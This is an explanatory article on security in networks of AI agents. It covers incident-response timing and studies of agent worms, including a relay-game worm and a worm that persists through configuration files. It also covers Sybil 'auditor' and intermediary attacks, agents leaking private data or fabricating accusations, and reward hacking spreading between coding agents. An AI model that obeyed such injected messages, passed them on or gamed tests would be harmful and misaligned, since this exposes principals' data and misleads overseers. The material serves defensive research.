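# Networks of interacting AI agents: why detection and response lag, and how the systems can be redesigned

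## Networks of AI agents and how security teams respond to incidents

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to choose and take actions. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that exchange messages or share resources. The agents may all belong to one organisation, or each may work for a different owner. Businesses connect agents because their departments depend on one another. For example, a personnel agent that registers a new employee needs an IT agent to open an account and a finance agent to set up pay. These connections can also carry mistakes and hostile instructions from one agent to the next, sometimes faster than security teams can notice and stop them.

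### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only returns text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Gradient Institute, describes the software, known as scaffolding, that turns a model into an agent. Scaffolding reads the model's output, carries out the action it specifies and feeds the result back to the model as new text. The model then writes its next step, and the loop continues until the task ends.

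An agent acts through tools, which are functions that the model can call, for example to search a database, run code or send an email. Its memory is whatever it keeps from one step or one day to the next, either in the model's current input or in files that it can reopen later. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from fixed workflows, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps and the model only fills some of them in. An agent's model chooses the steps as it goes, which lets the agent handle requests that nobody foresaw but also makes its behaviour harder to predict.

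An online shop might use three agents to handle refunds. A reception agent reads customers' emails and looks up their orders, an accounts agent checks each claim against the shop's rules, and a payments agent can send money. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the reception agent summarises the complaint, the accounts agent approves it, and the payments agent transfers £40. All three agents act on behalf of the shop, which is their principal.

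### How agents reach one another

The simplest way for agents to interact is by direct message, usually in ordinary language. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) treats this free-form communication as one of the main differences between agent networks and older distributed software. A conventional payments program accepts only an order number and an amount, while a payments agent receives a paragraph, any part of which can affect what it does next.

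The shop could instead install a coordinating agent that splits each case into parts, assigns them to other agents and combines the answers. Messages then go through the coordinator, and the other agents rarely see the whole task, so a bad decision by the coordinator affects all of them. Agents can also work as a group without a coordinator, with each one able to message any other.

A forum increases contact between agents further, because one post can reach every agent that reads the forum. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes an internal platform on which more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in a public forum, sent direct messages and traded goods. A timer woke each agent every few minutes, so agents read and answered without a person asking them to.

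Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. If the shop's three agents keep a common notes file, what the reception agent writes there on Monday becomes input for the payments agent on Tuesday. Any store that one agent can write to and another can read is shared writable state, and its designers may never have meant it for communication. The research organisation Redwood Research found, for example, that about 1,200 agents of the AI developer OpenAI used a file cache as a message board in July 2026. In their definition of a multi-agent system, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues count changes to a shared environment as interaction, alongside direct communication.

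### Prompt injection and sandboxes

A language model receives its principal's instructions, a customer's email and a message from another agent all as text. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only read. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow that person's instructions instead of its principal's. In the shop, a customer could add a line to the complaint telling whoever processes it to treat the claim as approved.

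With a single agent, the damage depends on that agent's tools. With three agents, the reception agent may repeat the line in its summary, and the accounts agent then receives it from another agent in the system instead of from an outsider. Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* that a system can fail in this way even when every agent has strong technical protection, because one corrupted exchange can travel along the whole chain of delegated tasks.

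A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that keeps a program away from other systems. The shop might let an agent run code inside a sandbox that has no connection to the bank or the customer database. Security specialists call a failure of this barrier a sandbox escape. A sandbox limits which systems a program can touch, but not the content of the messages the program is allowed to send. Two sandboxes that can both write to the same file store also have a channel between them, even if they are otherwise well isolated.

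### Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

Each of the three refund agents might pass every test that its builder sets, and the refund system might still fail. Reid and colleagues put the general claim as follows: a collection of safe agents need not be a safe collection of agents. They give five reasons:

- The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially when agents work together, so behaviour that worked for one agent alone may not work among several.
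- Each agent sees only part of the task and decides on incomplete information.
- Agents are poor judges of one another's competence, and they accept flawed information uncritically.
- Agents keep adapting to one another, which can suddenly break a pattern of cooperation that used to be stable.
- Early mistakes set the course for later steps, and recovery becomes harder as the work goes on.

Reid and colleagues then describe six kinds of failure, with invented business cases. In a cascading reliability failure, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports 105,000 units instead of 10,500. Three other agents then act competently on the wrong number. The procurement agent orders material, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A communication failure can happen even when no agent misreads data. After a power cut, a grid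 agent reports that a substation is "stable", an engineering term for out of immediate danger. A public communications agent takes the word to mean "repaired" and announces that residents can use power normally. When they do, the substation fails again.

Extra agents that check the work may add less protection than expected. Five fraud-detection agents that all run on versions of one language model share its blind spots, so a new kind of fraud can get past all five, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. Conformity bias arises while the agents talk to each other. One agent confidently makes a claim, others agree, and each agreement increases the pressure on the rest to agree, even though no agent had good grounds for the claim at the start.

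The remaining two kinds concern coordination. An agent with a deficient "theory of mind" fails to account for what other agents know or are about to do. For example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles. One agent orders a huge stock while another raises the price by 250%, and customers stop buying as the goods arrive. Mixed motives appear when agents have separate targets, such as when an inventory agent must keep products available while a cash-flow agent must keep money free. When the cash-flow agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999, so both agents meet their targets but the company loses money.

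These cases illustrate how such failures can occur, but not how often they do. Reid and colleagues also consider only agents controlled by one organisation and do not address hostile participants. They acknowledge that connecting agents sometimes helps, since several agents voting on an answer can correct individual errors. Still, it is hard to dispute their claim that good test results for each agent do not establish that the whole system will behave well.

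Safeguards that hold for each AI model separately can fail when models are combined. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Jones and colleagues (2024) split harmful programming tasks between two language models. A capable model that refused harmful requests did the difficult but innocent-looking parts, and a weaker model with fewer restrictions did the rest. When the task was to produce vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while a combination of Claude 3 Opus and a Llama 2 model without working safeguards succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment tested deliberate misuse by an adversary, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen by accident.

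*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, whereas models such as GPT-5 succumbed when Microsoft's researchers sent a hostile message through a network of agents. This comparison is weaker evidence because the models differed as well as the settings, and the difference in models might explain much of the result.

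### The origins of multi-agent security

Researchers named the field at a workshop during the 2023 machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the first broad survey in February 2025, in which Hammond and colleagues sorted failures by the agents' goals and whether the agents are supposed to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two of the shop's agents each refund the same kettle. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. For example, the shop's agent and a customer's own agent might escalate a dispute that both sides would rather settle. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, as when the pricing agents of rival shops keep prices high.

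Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these outcomes. One is network effects, where a small change in some agents or their connections can greatly change the behaviour of the group. Another is security, which covers new methods of attack and new places to attack. They describe computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, as the classic threat that depends on a network, and they cite early evidence that similar attacks work on language-model agents. They described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare at the time.

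Schroeder de Witt and colleagues followed in May 2025 with a research programme for the field. They call security in these systems "non-compositional", meaning that nobody can derive the safety of the whole from the safety of the parts. They go further than Reid and colleagues by including agents that deceive or secretly cooperate, and by arguing that even a complete record of the messages may not expose such cooperation, which can look identical to ordinary traffic. They acknowledge that they are anticipating threats, many of which have rarely been observed in practice so far. Their catalogue is therefore a guide to which threats the structure of these systems permits, but not to how often those threats occur.

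A large failure can happen without deception. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 column on Schneier on Security, describes a hypothetical failure in which every agent does the job its owner gave it. After an outage at one internet provider, companies' agents start up servers at other providers, whose own agents mistake the rush for an attack and shut customers out.

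### How a security team responds

Security teams have an established routine for responding to trouble in computer systems. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It defines an event as anything observable that happens in a system, such as a login, and an incident as an occurrence that endangers information or systems, or that breaks the law or the organisation's security rules. Much of the early work is finding a few incidents among a great many events.

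The routine starts with logging. Each system records what it does, and the team collects the records on a small number of servers so that software can compare them. In the refund system, useful records would include every message between agents and every use of a tool. Monitoring software filters the records down to an amount that people can read and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The team has to tune the software's sensitivity, because a setting that catches more attacks also produces more false alarms.

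The next step is triage, in which an analyst checks whether an incident has occurred and estimates its severity and urgency. Because staff are limited, Nelson and colleagues advise teams to rank incidents by risk rather than handle them in order of arrival.

Someone must then decide whether to disconnect the affected system. Disconnecting it at once limits the damage, while leaving it running for a time lets investigators watch the attacker and learn how far the intrusion reaches. The decision also depends on who has the authority to make it. An organisation's leaders may reserve the right to shut down a critical service, and if an outside supplier runs the service, the contract determines whether the supplier may switch it off without asking. Nelson and colleagues recommend a written policy that states in advance who may disconnect which systems.

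Containment stops the damage from growing, for example by disabling a service or revoking an account's access. Recovery restores normal operation, often from backups. When the institute issued its previous guide in 2012, response and recovery usually took a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

### The stopping delay

For a harmful process that spreads, the important quantity is the time that passes before it ends. The stopping delay runs from the first harmful action to the end of the harmful activity, and it has three parts:

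stopping delay = time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Time to detect lasts until someone, or some program, has recognised the activity as an incident, so it includes triage. Time to decide lasts until a person or a rule with the necessary authority orders a response. Time to act lasts until the response takes effect. Recovery comes afterwards and does not count. An invented incident at the shop shows how the sum works:

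| Time | What happens | Part of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The payments agent sends the first false refund | The delay begins |
| 09:20 | Monitoring software raises an alert about the number of refunds | Detection continues |
| 10:00 | An analyst, who opened the alert at 09:50, confirms an incident | Time to detect: 60 minutes |
| 10:25 | The head of operations agrees to suspend all refunds | Time to decide: 25 minutes |
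| 10:30 | An engineer withdraws the payments agent's access to the bank | Time to act: 5 minutes |

The stopping delay is 90 minutes. A faster off-switch could save at most five of them, whereas the alert alone lay unopened for thirty.

The sum is also correct only if the harm ends with the payments agent. If the reception agent has meanwhile copied the hostile instruction into the common notes file, other agents may act on it after 10:30, and the delay lasts until the last of them stops. Similarly, Nelson and colleagues warn that in ordinary networks, a team that searches only the systems it already knows about may underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere indefinitely.

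AI agents make each stage of incident response harder. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. They concluded that a human supervisor may see only the final output when the decisive step happened earlier, in a tool call or a delegated task. Another company may hold the logs, and the agent may act faster than any person could review. These are expert judgements, unsupported by measured times, but they explain why putting a person nominally in charge is not enough. That person also needs the information, authority and technical means to intervene.

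One response is to automate the urgent steps. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026 recommends continuous monitoring and automated containment that works at the speed of the AI systems. In the shop, these measures could remove most of the hour of detection and the twenty-five minutes of waiting for the head of operations. They would also give a program the authority to halt every refund, including legitimate ones, a kind of decision that organisations now often reserve for their leaders.

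## How one hostile message spreads through a network of agents

Automated containment matters most when an attack spreads from agent to agent without further help from the attacker. An agent worm is a message that spreads this way by making each agent that receives it carry out an instruction and then pass the message on. Each transfer from one agent to the next is called a hop. An agent worm needs only agents that follow requests from other agents and can send messages, whereas a conventional computer worm needs a software flaw in every machine it enters.

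### Microsoft's test platform

In April 2026, Microsoft Research tested a worm and three other attacks on the internal platform of more than 100 agents described above. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and variants of GPT-5. Each agent kept a lasting record of its activity. By the time of the tests, the agents had weeks of conversations and established reputations. Because the agents woke on a timer, an attack could continue while their human principals were doing something else.

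The platform already had some limits. Agents voted on one another's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to certain tools. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts, and the platform capped how often each agent could use its tools.

### A message that agents relayed themselves

The researchers sent one agent a single message, presented as a relay game. It asked the agent to fetch private data from its principal's digital wallet, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group received the message, disclosed the data and chose the next recipient themselves.

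After six hops the message returned to the first agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. It stopped only when agents reached the caps on their actions. By then it had triggered over 100 calls to language models, paid for by the victims' principals, and used up capacity that the agents might have needed for other work. The 30-minute wait applied to posts, but the worm spread through messages between agents.

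None of the six agents could see the worm as a whole. Each received a request from another agent and sent one on, and someone would have needed a record of all the messages to see the same instructions moving around the group. Still, the request itself was suspicious because it asked for private financial data. Any of the six could have stopped the spread by refusing. A human team would have had little time to step in, since the analyst in the refund example needed an hour just to confirm the incident.

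Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages passed through more than 100 agents. The original account gives the number as six, and the whole platform has roughly 100 agents.

### A false accusation

In the second attack, the researchers manipulated a trusted agent into posting on the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few more agents to upvote the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented supporting details, such as a claim that the accused agent had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes.

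An agent that opened this thread saw a post from a reputable source, followed by what looked like dozens of separate confirmations. It could not see who had prompted the post or the first replies, because the attacker never posted. The accusing agent's principal had neither written nor approved the accusation. The voting system, meant to restrain bad behaviour, made the false claim more visible, which drew in more agents. This resembles the conformity bias that Reid and colleagues describe, except that here an attacker started it deliberately.

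### Three fake auditors

The third attack exploited agents that try to check what they hear. The researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names, using only the normal sign-up. Each wrote to a victim about the same invented audit, in different words, and named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. This is called a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as several independent participants.

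Many agents complied. One received all three messages within eight seconds and replied with the names of five of its real correspondents, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another worked through a checklist and disclosed its earlier interactions. A third added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, so the attacker's influence could outlast the conversation. A few agents refused, one of them on the grounds that agreement among several messages did not prove they were legitimate.

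Checking with a second source is normally good practice, but it failed here because one person controlled all three accounts, so every check led back to that person. A victim had no way to discover this, because nothing in the messages revealed it. The victim could still have refused to hand over private data whatever the auditors told it, as some agents did.

### A request through an intermediary

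In the last attack, the target agent had sensitive details about its principal, including a disability accommodation and a medical schedule. The researchers told another agent that it was the target's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the target's setup and report back. They never contacted the target themselves.

The intermediary replaced these words with a longer, friendlier request of its own, which it then turned into a questionnaire. Over five messages the target disclosed the disability accommodation, the medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact, and the intermediary passed everything to the attacker.

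The target saw what looked like an offer of help from another agent, and the intermediary saw only an ordinary task. No trace of the attacker remained after the first hop, so a filter searching for the attacker's original wording would have found nothing in the messages that reached the target. Microsoft Research concludes that only someone who follows messages across the network can recognise this pattern. In other cases, agents passed invented security alerts to their human principals, so the attack also reached people the attacker had never contacted.

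Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, found related problems outside this platform. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* draws on twelve months of tests against deployed systems. The team warns that a compromised agent can claim a false identity or inflated permissions, and that a coordinating agent may accept the claim without checking it. The team also found that attackers could escalate in small steps, none of which looked clearly abnormal by itself. Most of the systems lacked the whole-session analysis needed to detect this.

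### Protective habits that spread

Useful behaviour also spread between agents on the experimental platform. One agent, whose instructions contained only a general line about protecting its principal's private data, began to post frequent warnings about suspicious content. After the attacks set off a discussion, another agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the most popular posts on the forum. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents picked up these norms before encountering any attack.

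This is encouraging but weak evidence for a defence. Only a few agents started such behaviour, and Microsoft Research did not measure how much it reduced the success of attacks. The manifesto also spread through the same forum as the false accusation, and an agent that adopts a good norm because other agents repeat it may adopt a bad one the same way.

The experiment as a whole has similar limits. It covered one platform, run by one company, and the worm test involved six agents. The published results are counts from particular attacks, with no success rates over repeated trials and no breakdown by model. They show that these attacks can work, but an operator can't use them to estimate how often the attacks would succeed.

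### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave their agents much more freedom. Six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, email, files and a command line. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Most of the documented failures involved one agent and a person, but several involved other agents.

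In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" for the group's chat server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. Ash also shared the link with an agent called Jarvis, although neither a person nor the document had told it to, which gave the researcher a possible route to a second agent.

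Another researcher impersonated Ash's owner and told Ash about an invented threat from a named man. Ash emailed a warning to its whole contact list and tried to publish it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post failed because Ash's account was suspended for an unrelated reason. Several participants in the study asked about the email within minutes of receiving it.

In a third test, a researcher created a loop by asking two agents to reply to each other's messages, each time with a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. That is little computing for nine days, so the loop was much less intense than Microsoft's twelve-minute worm. However, the agents could use their tools without restriction, and nothing in the setup would have ended the exchange automatically.

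The agents also stopped some attacks. When a researcher asked one to publish a fake system notice with hidden instructions for other agents, the agent decoded the instructions, identified them as an attempt to extract data and refused. In another case, an agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both. Mira had already moved a file on request, but then announced that it would refuse such requests in future.

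Agreement between agents was less reassuring in another case. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and alleging that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly refused to believe this. But they checked the claim by asking the same account that the email said was stolen, and then treated each other's agreement as further evidence. If the account really had been stolen, both would have trusted the impostor.

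Shapira and colleagues tested whether serious failures were possible but did not try to estimate how common they are. People started most of the agents' actions, and the timers that should have let the agents work alone often malfunctioned. These cases are therefore better evidence about what agents pass to one another than about how fast an attack would spread through a fully automatic network.

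### How far and how fast worms spread

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, had earlier measured how fast such attacks spread in simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that ran on GPT-4o and talked in random pairs. One agent in each town started with a self-copying message. The message reached every agent by turn 4.7 on average in towns of 10, and by turn 6.3 in towns of 20. Their figures for towns of 50 imply about 11 turns, so reaching five times as many agents took little more than twice as long.

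The message spread almost exponentially at first, then slowed as carriers increasingly met agents that already had it. This produces the S-shaped logistic curve seen in epidemics. The spread depended on agents recalling the message, and they recalled only the three memories that their software ranked highest, partly by importance. When the message did not manipulate its own importance rating, the infection died out after three turns.

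In a separate test, Lee and Tiwari arranged the agents in a line and let each see only part of the earlier conversation. An instruction that did not copy itself rarely got past two agents, but one that did could continue down the line.

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo are now old models, and an agent's record in these towns was only a store of past conversations. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm* (first titled *ClawWorm*), applied the idea to unmodified OpenClaw software, which had over 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent reads a set of configuration files at the start of every session and treats them as authoritative. The worm gets the agent to write the hostile instructions into one of these files. The agent follows them after each restart and passes them to other agents during ordinary conversation.

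Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. Over 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks met all three conditions. The infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, and these extra attempts mattered a great deal for some models:

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Estimated R |
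|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 2.0 |

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other agents that each infected agent infects. An outbreak grows as long as R stays above 1. Zhang and colleagues estimated R by assuming that each infected agent meets five others per round and multiplying five by the measured success rate. For Minimax-M2.5, this gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2. R would be lower in a network with fewer connections.

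Success also depended on the route: attacks succeeded 82% of the time when the infected agent recommended a hostile add-on, 55% when it sent the instructions directly and 51% when it shared a web page. The add-on and the web page carried an exact copy of the instructions. With direct messages, each agent's model had to write the text out again, and commands gradually softened into suggestions. In chains that the researchers cut off at five hops, attacks lasted an average of 3.0 hops by direct message, 4.1 by web page and 4.8 by add-on.

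An infected agent could pass the worm on quickly. In one recorded run, an agent sent the message to a newcomer 1 minute 55 seconds after receiving it. The infection also lasted through restarts. In all 90 trials of persistence, the hostile text was still in the file after five restarts because no agent had removed it.

Some agents refused to run the harmful command but still passed the worm to others. Zhang and colleagues call these agents asymptomatic carriers. A security team that looked only for agents running harmful commands would overlook them, and the worm could then reach an agent that runs the command.

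The test system was simpler than a real network. All the agents ran on one computer and communicated through a simulated chat channel. In a busy channel, other messages might distract an agent from the hostile message, and a person might notice it.

More recent work suggests that infected agents differ widely in how many others they infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports simulated networks in which agents infected early each infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. Yet 53% of infected agents infected no one, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. An operator who can watch only a few agents closely should probably start with the ones that many others read.

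Rewording does not always weaken a worm either. In the same simulations, agents often dropped the exact instruction to spread the message but kept its goal. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed four kinds of harmful instruction along chains of 20 agents. Between steps, they deleted every file except one that defined the agent's personality. All four kinds survived to the end, and some changed along the way into versions that infected new agents more effectively. The team had used an evolutionary search to find messages that spread well, which may explain why these lasted longer than the direct messages in the OpenClaw tests.

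Other experiments found much less spread. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that most attempts to make agents in a small group chat reveal a secret failed. When one agent revealed it, the two others did not repeat it. In a second system, which had a coordinating agent, a hostile prompt failed in all five trials but succeeded in three of five when the attackers repeated it up to 15 times. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) covers 14 routes of attack on a six-agent system and reports an overall success rate of 31.2% before defences were added, about half the rate for OpenClaw. These experiments used different attacks and measures of success, so they do not contradict the higher figures, but they show that a connection between agents is not enough for a worm to spread.

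### Newer models alone and in networks

Worms might be a temporary problem if newer models resisted hostile messages from other agents as well as they resist hostile documents, but the evidence so far is mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the most advanced models were usually harder to infect. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an infection that started from the same three agents spread to nearly every agent when the network ran on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but some agents always escaped when it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

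A model's resistance to attack in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. *When Child Inherits* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models resisted a direct prompt injection but complied when another agent made the same request. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) compares how often models made a harmful change to their answer after reading a forged document and after receiving an unsupported claim from another agent. The rank correlation between the two rates was −0.76, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the models that best resisted forged documents tended to be among the most easily swayed by other agents. A buyer who chose a model because it resisted forged documents might end up with one that is worse than average in a network.

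A model's vulnerability also depends on the type of network. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, GPT-5.4 ignored an ideological message while it worked in a team of six coding agents. In a chain of agents modelled on OpenClaw, it was as vulnerable as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the hostile text in its own personality file, deleted it and warned the agent it was talking to. Agents with no task and an empty personality file were the easiest to infect. An explicit warning about such messages made agents almost immune.

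Newer models therefore often do better in networks than older ones, but less reliably than their results when tested alone would suggest. The size of this gap is uncertain. To measure it, researchers would have to run the same attack on the same model both alone and in a large network, which Microsoft's comparison did not do.

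## How harmful behaviour spreads when nobody is attacking

Agents, and even much simpler programs, can push one another into harmful behaviour when every owner has given an ordinary instruction. Unlike a worm, this doesn't require anyone to write a first hostile message. One cause is a feedback loop, in which a program's output changes what other programs do and comes back to it as a larger input. Another is imitation, in which an agent does what it sees other agents doing.

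### Two pricing programs and a biology book

In spring 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the cause by checking the prices each day (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011).

Once a day, a program run by the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

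0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

which is a rise of about 27% a day. When Eisen's laboratory first looked, bordeebook's copy cost about $2.2 million. Ten rounds multiply a price by about 10.8. The copy of Eisen's account in the AI Incident Database gives the peak as $23,698,655.93, on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97.

Both rules had a plausible purpose. The seller profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Neither program checked whether its price was sensible, but against a rival with a fixed price of $50, profnath's program would have set a price of $49.92 and bordeebook's $63.53, and both would have stayed there. The prices spiralled only because each program responded to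 the other and the product of the two factors was greater than 1.

Language-model agents can create similar loops. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests. One agent can reasonably retry when a queue is busy, but the queue gets worse when every agent does so.

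### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents learn reward hacking from one another. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work. Vaid ran 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents (counting each agent once per round) running on six commercial models.

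Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent submitted correct code or reported the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

In Vaid's experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that shared a record of their teammates' code and whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

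Nobody planted the first cheats in these teams, yet 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

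A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats in the record | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

### Why rejection did not stop it

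An accepted cheat gives other agents both a sign that the system permits cheating and an example of code that works. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents identical code with different labels. When the record labelled the code accepted, agents copied it in 96% of cases. This fell to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Permission clearly mattered, but agents still copied the code in most cases after the system had withdrawn permission.

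In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would reduce cheating.

Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the code had no label, a chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

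Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were still more likely to cheat later in the same conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively, so little of the effect passed through the notes.

### One cheater among 256 agents

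Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings, but reached only 12% when they did.

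The planted cheater cannot have caused most of the early cheating. It had only six neighbours, about 3% of the free agents, yet 11% of them cheated in the next round. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. Cheating also depended on the problem, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem used in the networks.

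### When cheating grows and when it fades

Researchers at Meta tested whether cheating continues after the first cheater has left (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*). They trained two small models on a flawed check until both often cheated, then gave their passing solutions to other models as examples. After seeing five examples from the more influential small model, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. Cheating also spread through shared memory and through written plans, which honest coding agents then carried out.

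In some chains of agents working on hard tasks, cheating became more common from each agent to the next, although only the first agent had read the original cheater's work. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the agents added comments to the code justifying the cheating, and these comments became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain.

Hu and colleagues derive a growth factor for cheating while it is still rare:

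R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of earlier solutions an agent reads, θ is the probability that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is the probability that it solves the task when none is. This R has the same threshold of 1 as a worm's reproduction number, but it measures growth in the share of cheats among passing solutions.

Suppose an agent reads five solutions and cheats 10% of the time when one of them is a cheat. If it solves 80% of tasks honestly, R is 5 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.625, and cheating fades because honest solutions displace it. If the tasks are harder and it solves only 20% honestly, R is 2.5. Cheating therefore spreads most easily on tasks that agents usually fail to solve honestly.

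### Groups that settle on the wrong answer

Imitation can affect a group even when there is no check to pass. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions. One agent at a time learned what all the others supported and chose again, without remembering earlier choices. For nearly all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the same curve:

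P = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

In this formula, m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports the second opinion to 1 if everyone supports the first. β is the pull of the majority, and h is the model's own leaning. Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, which keeps P between 0 and 1.

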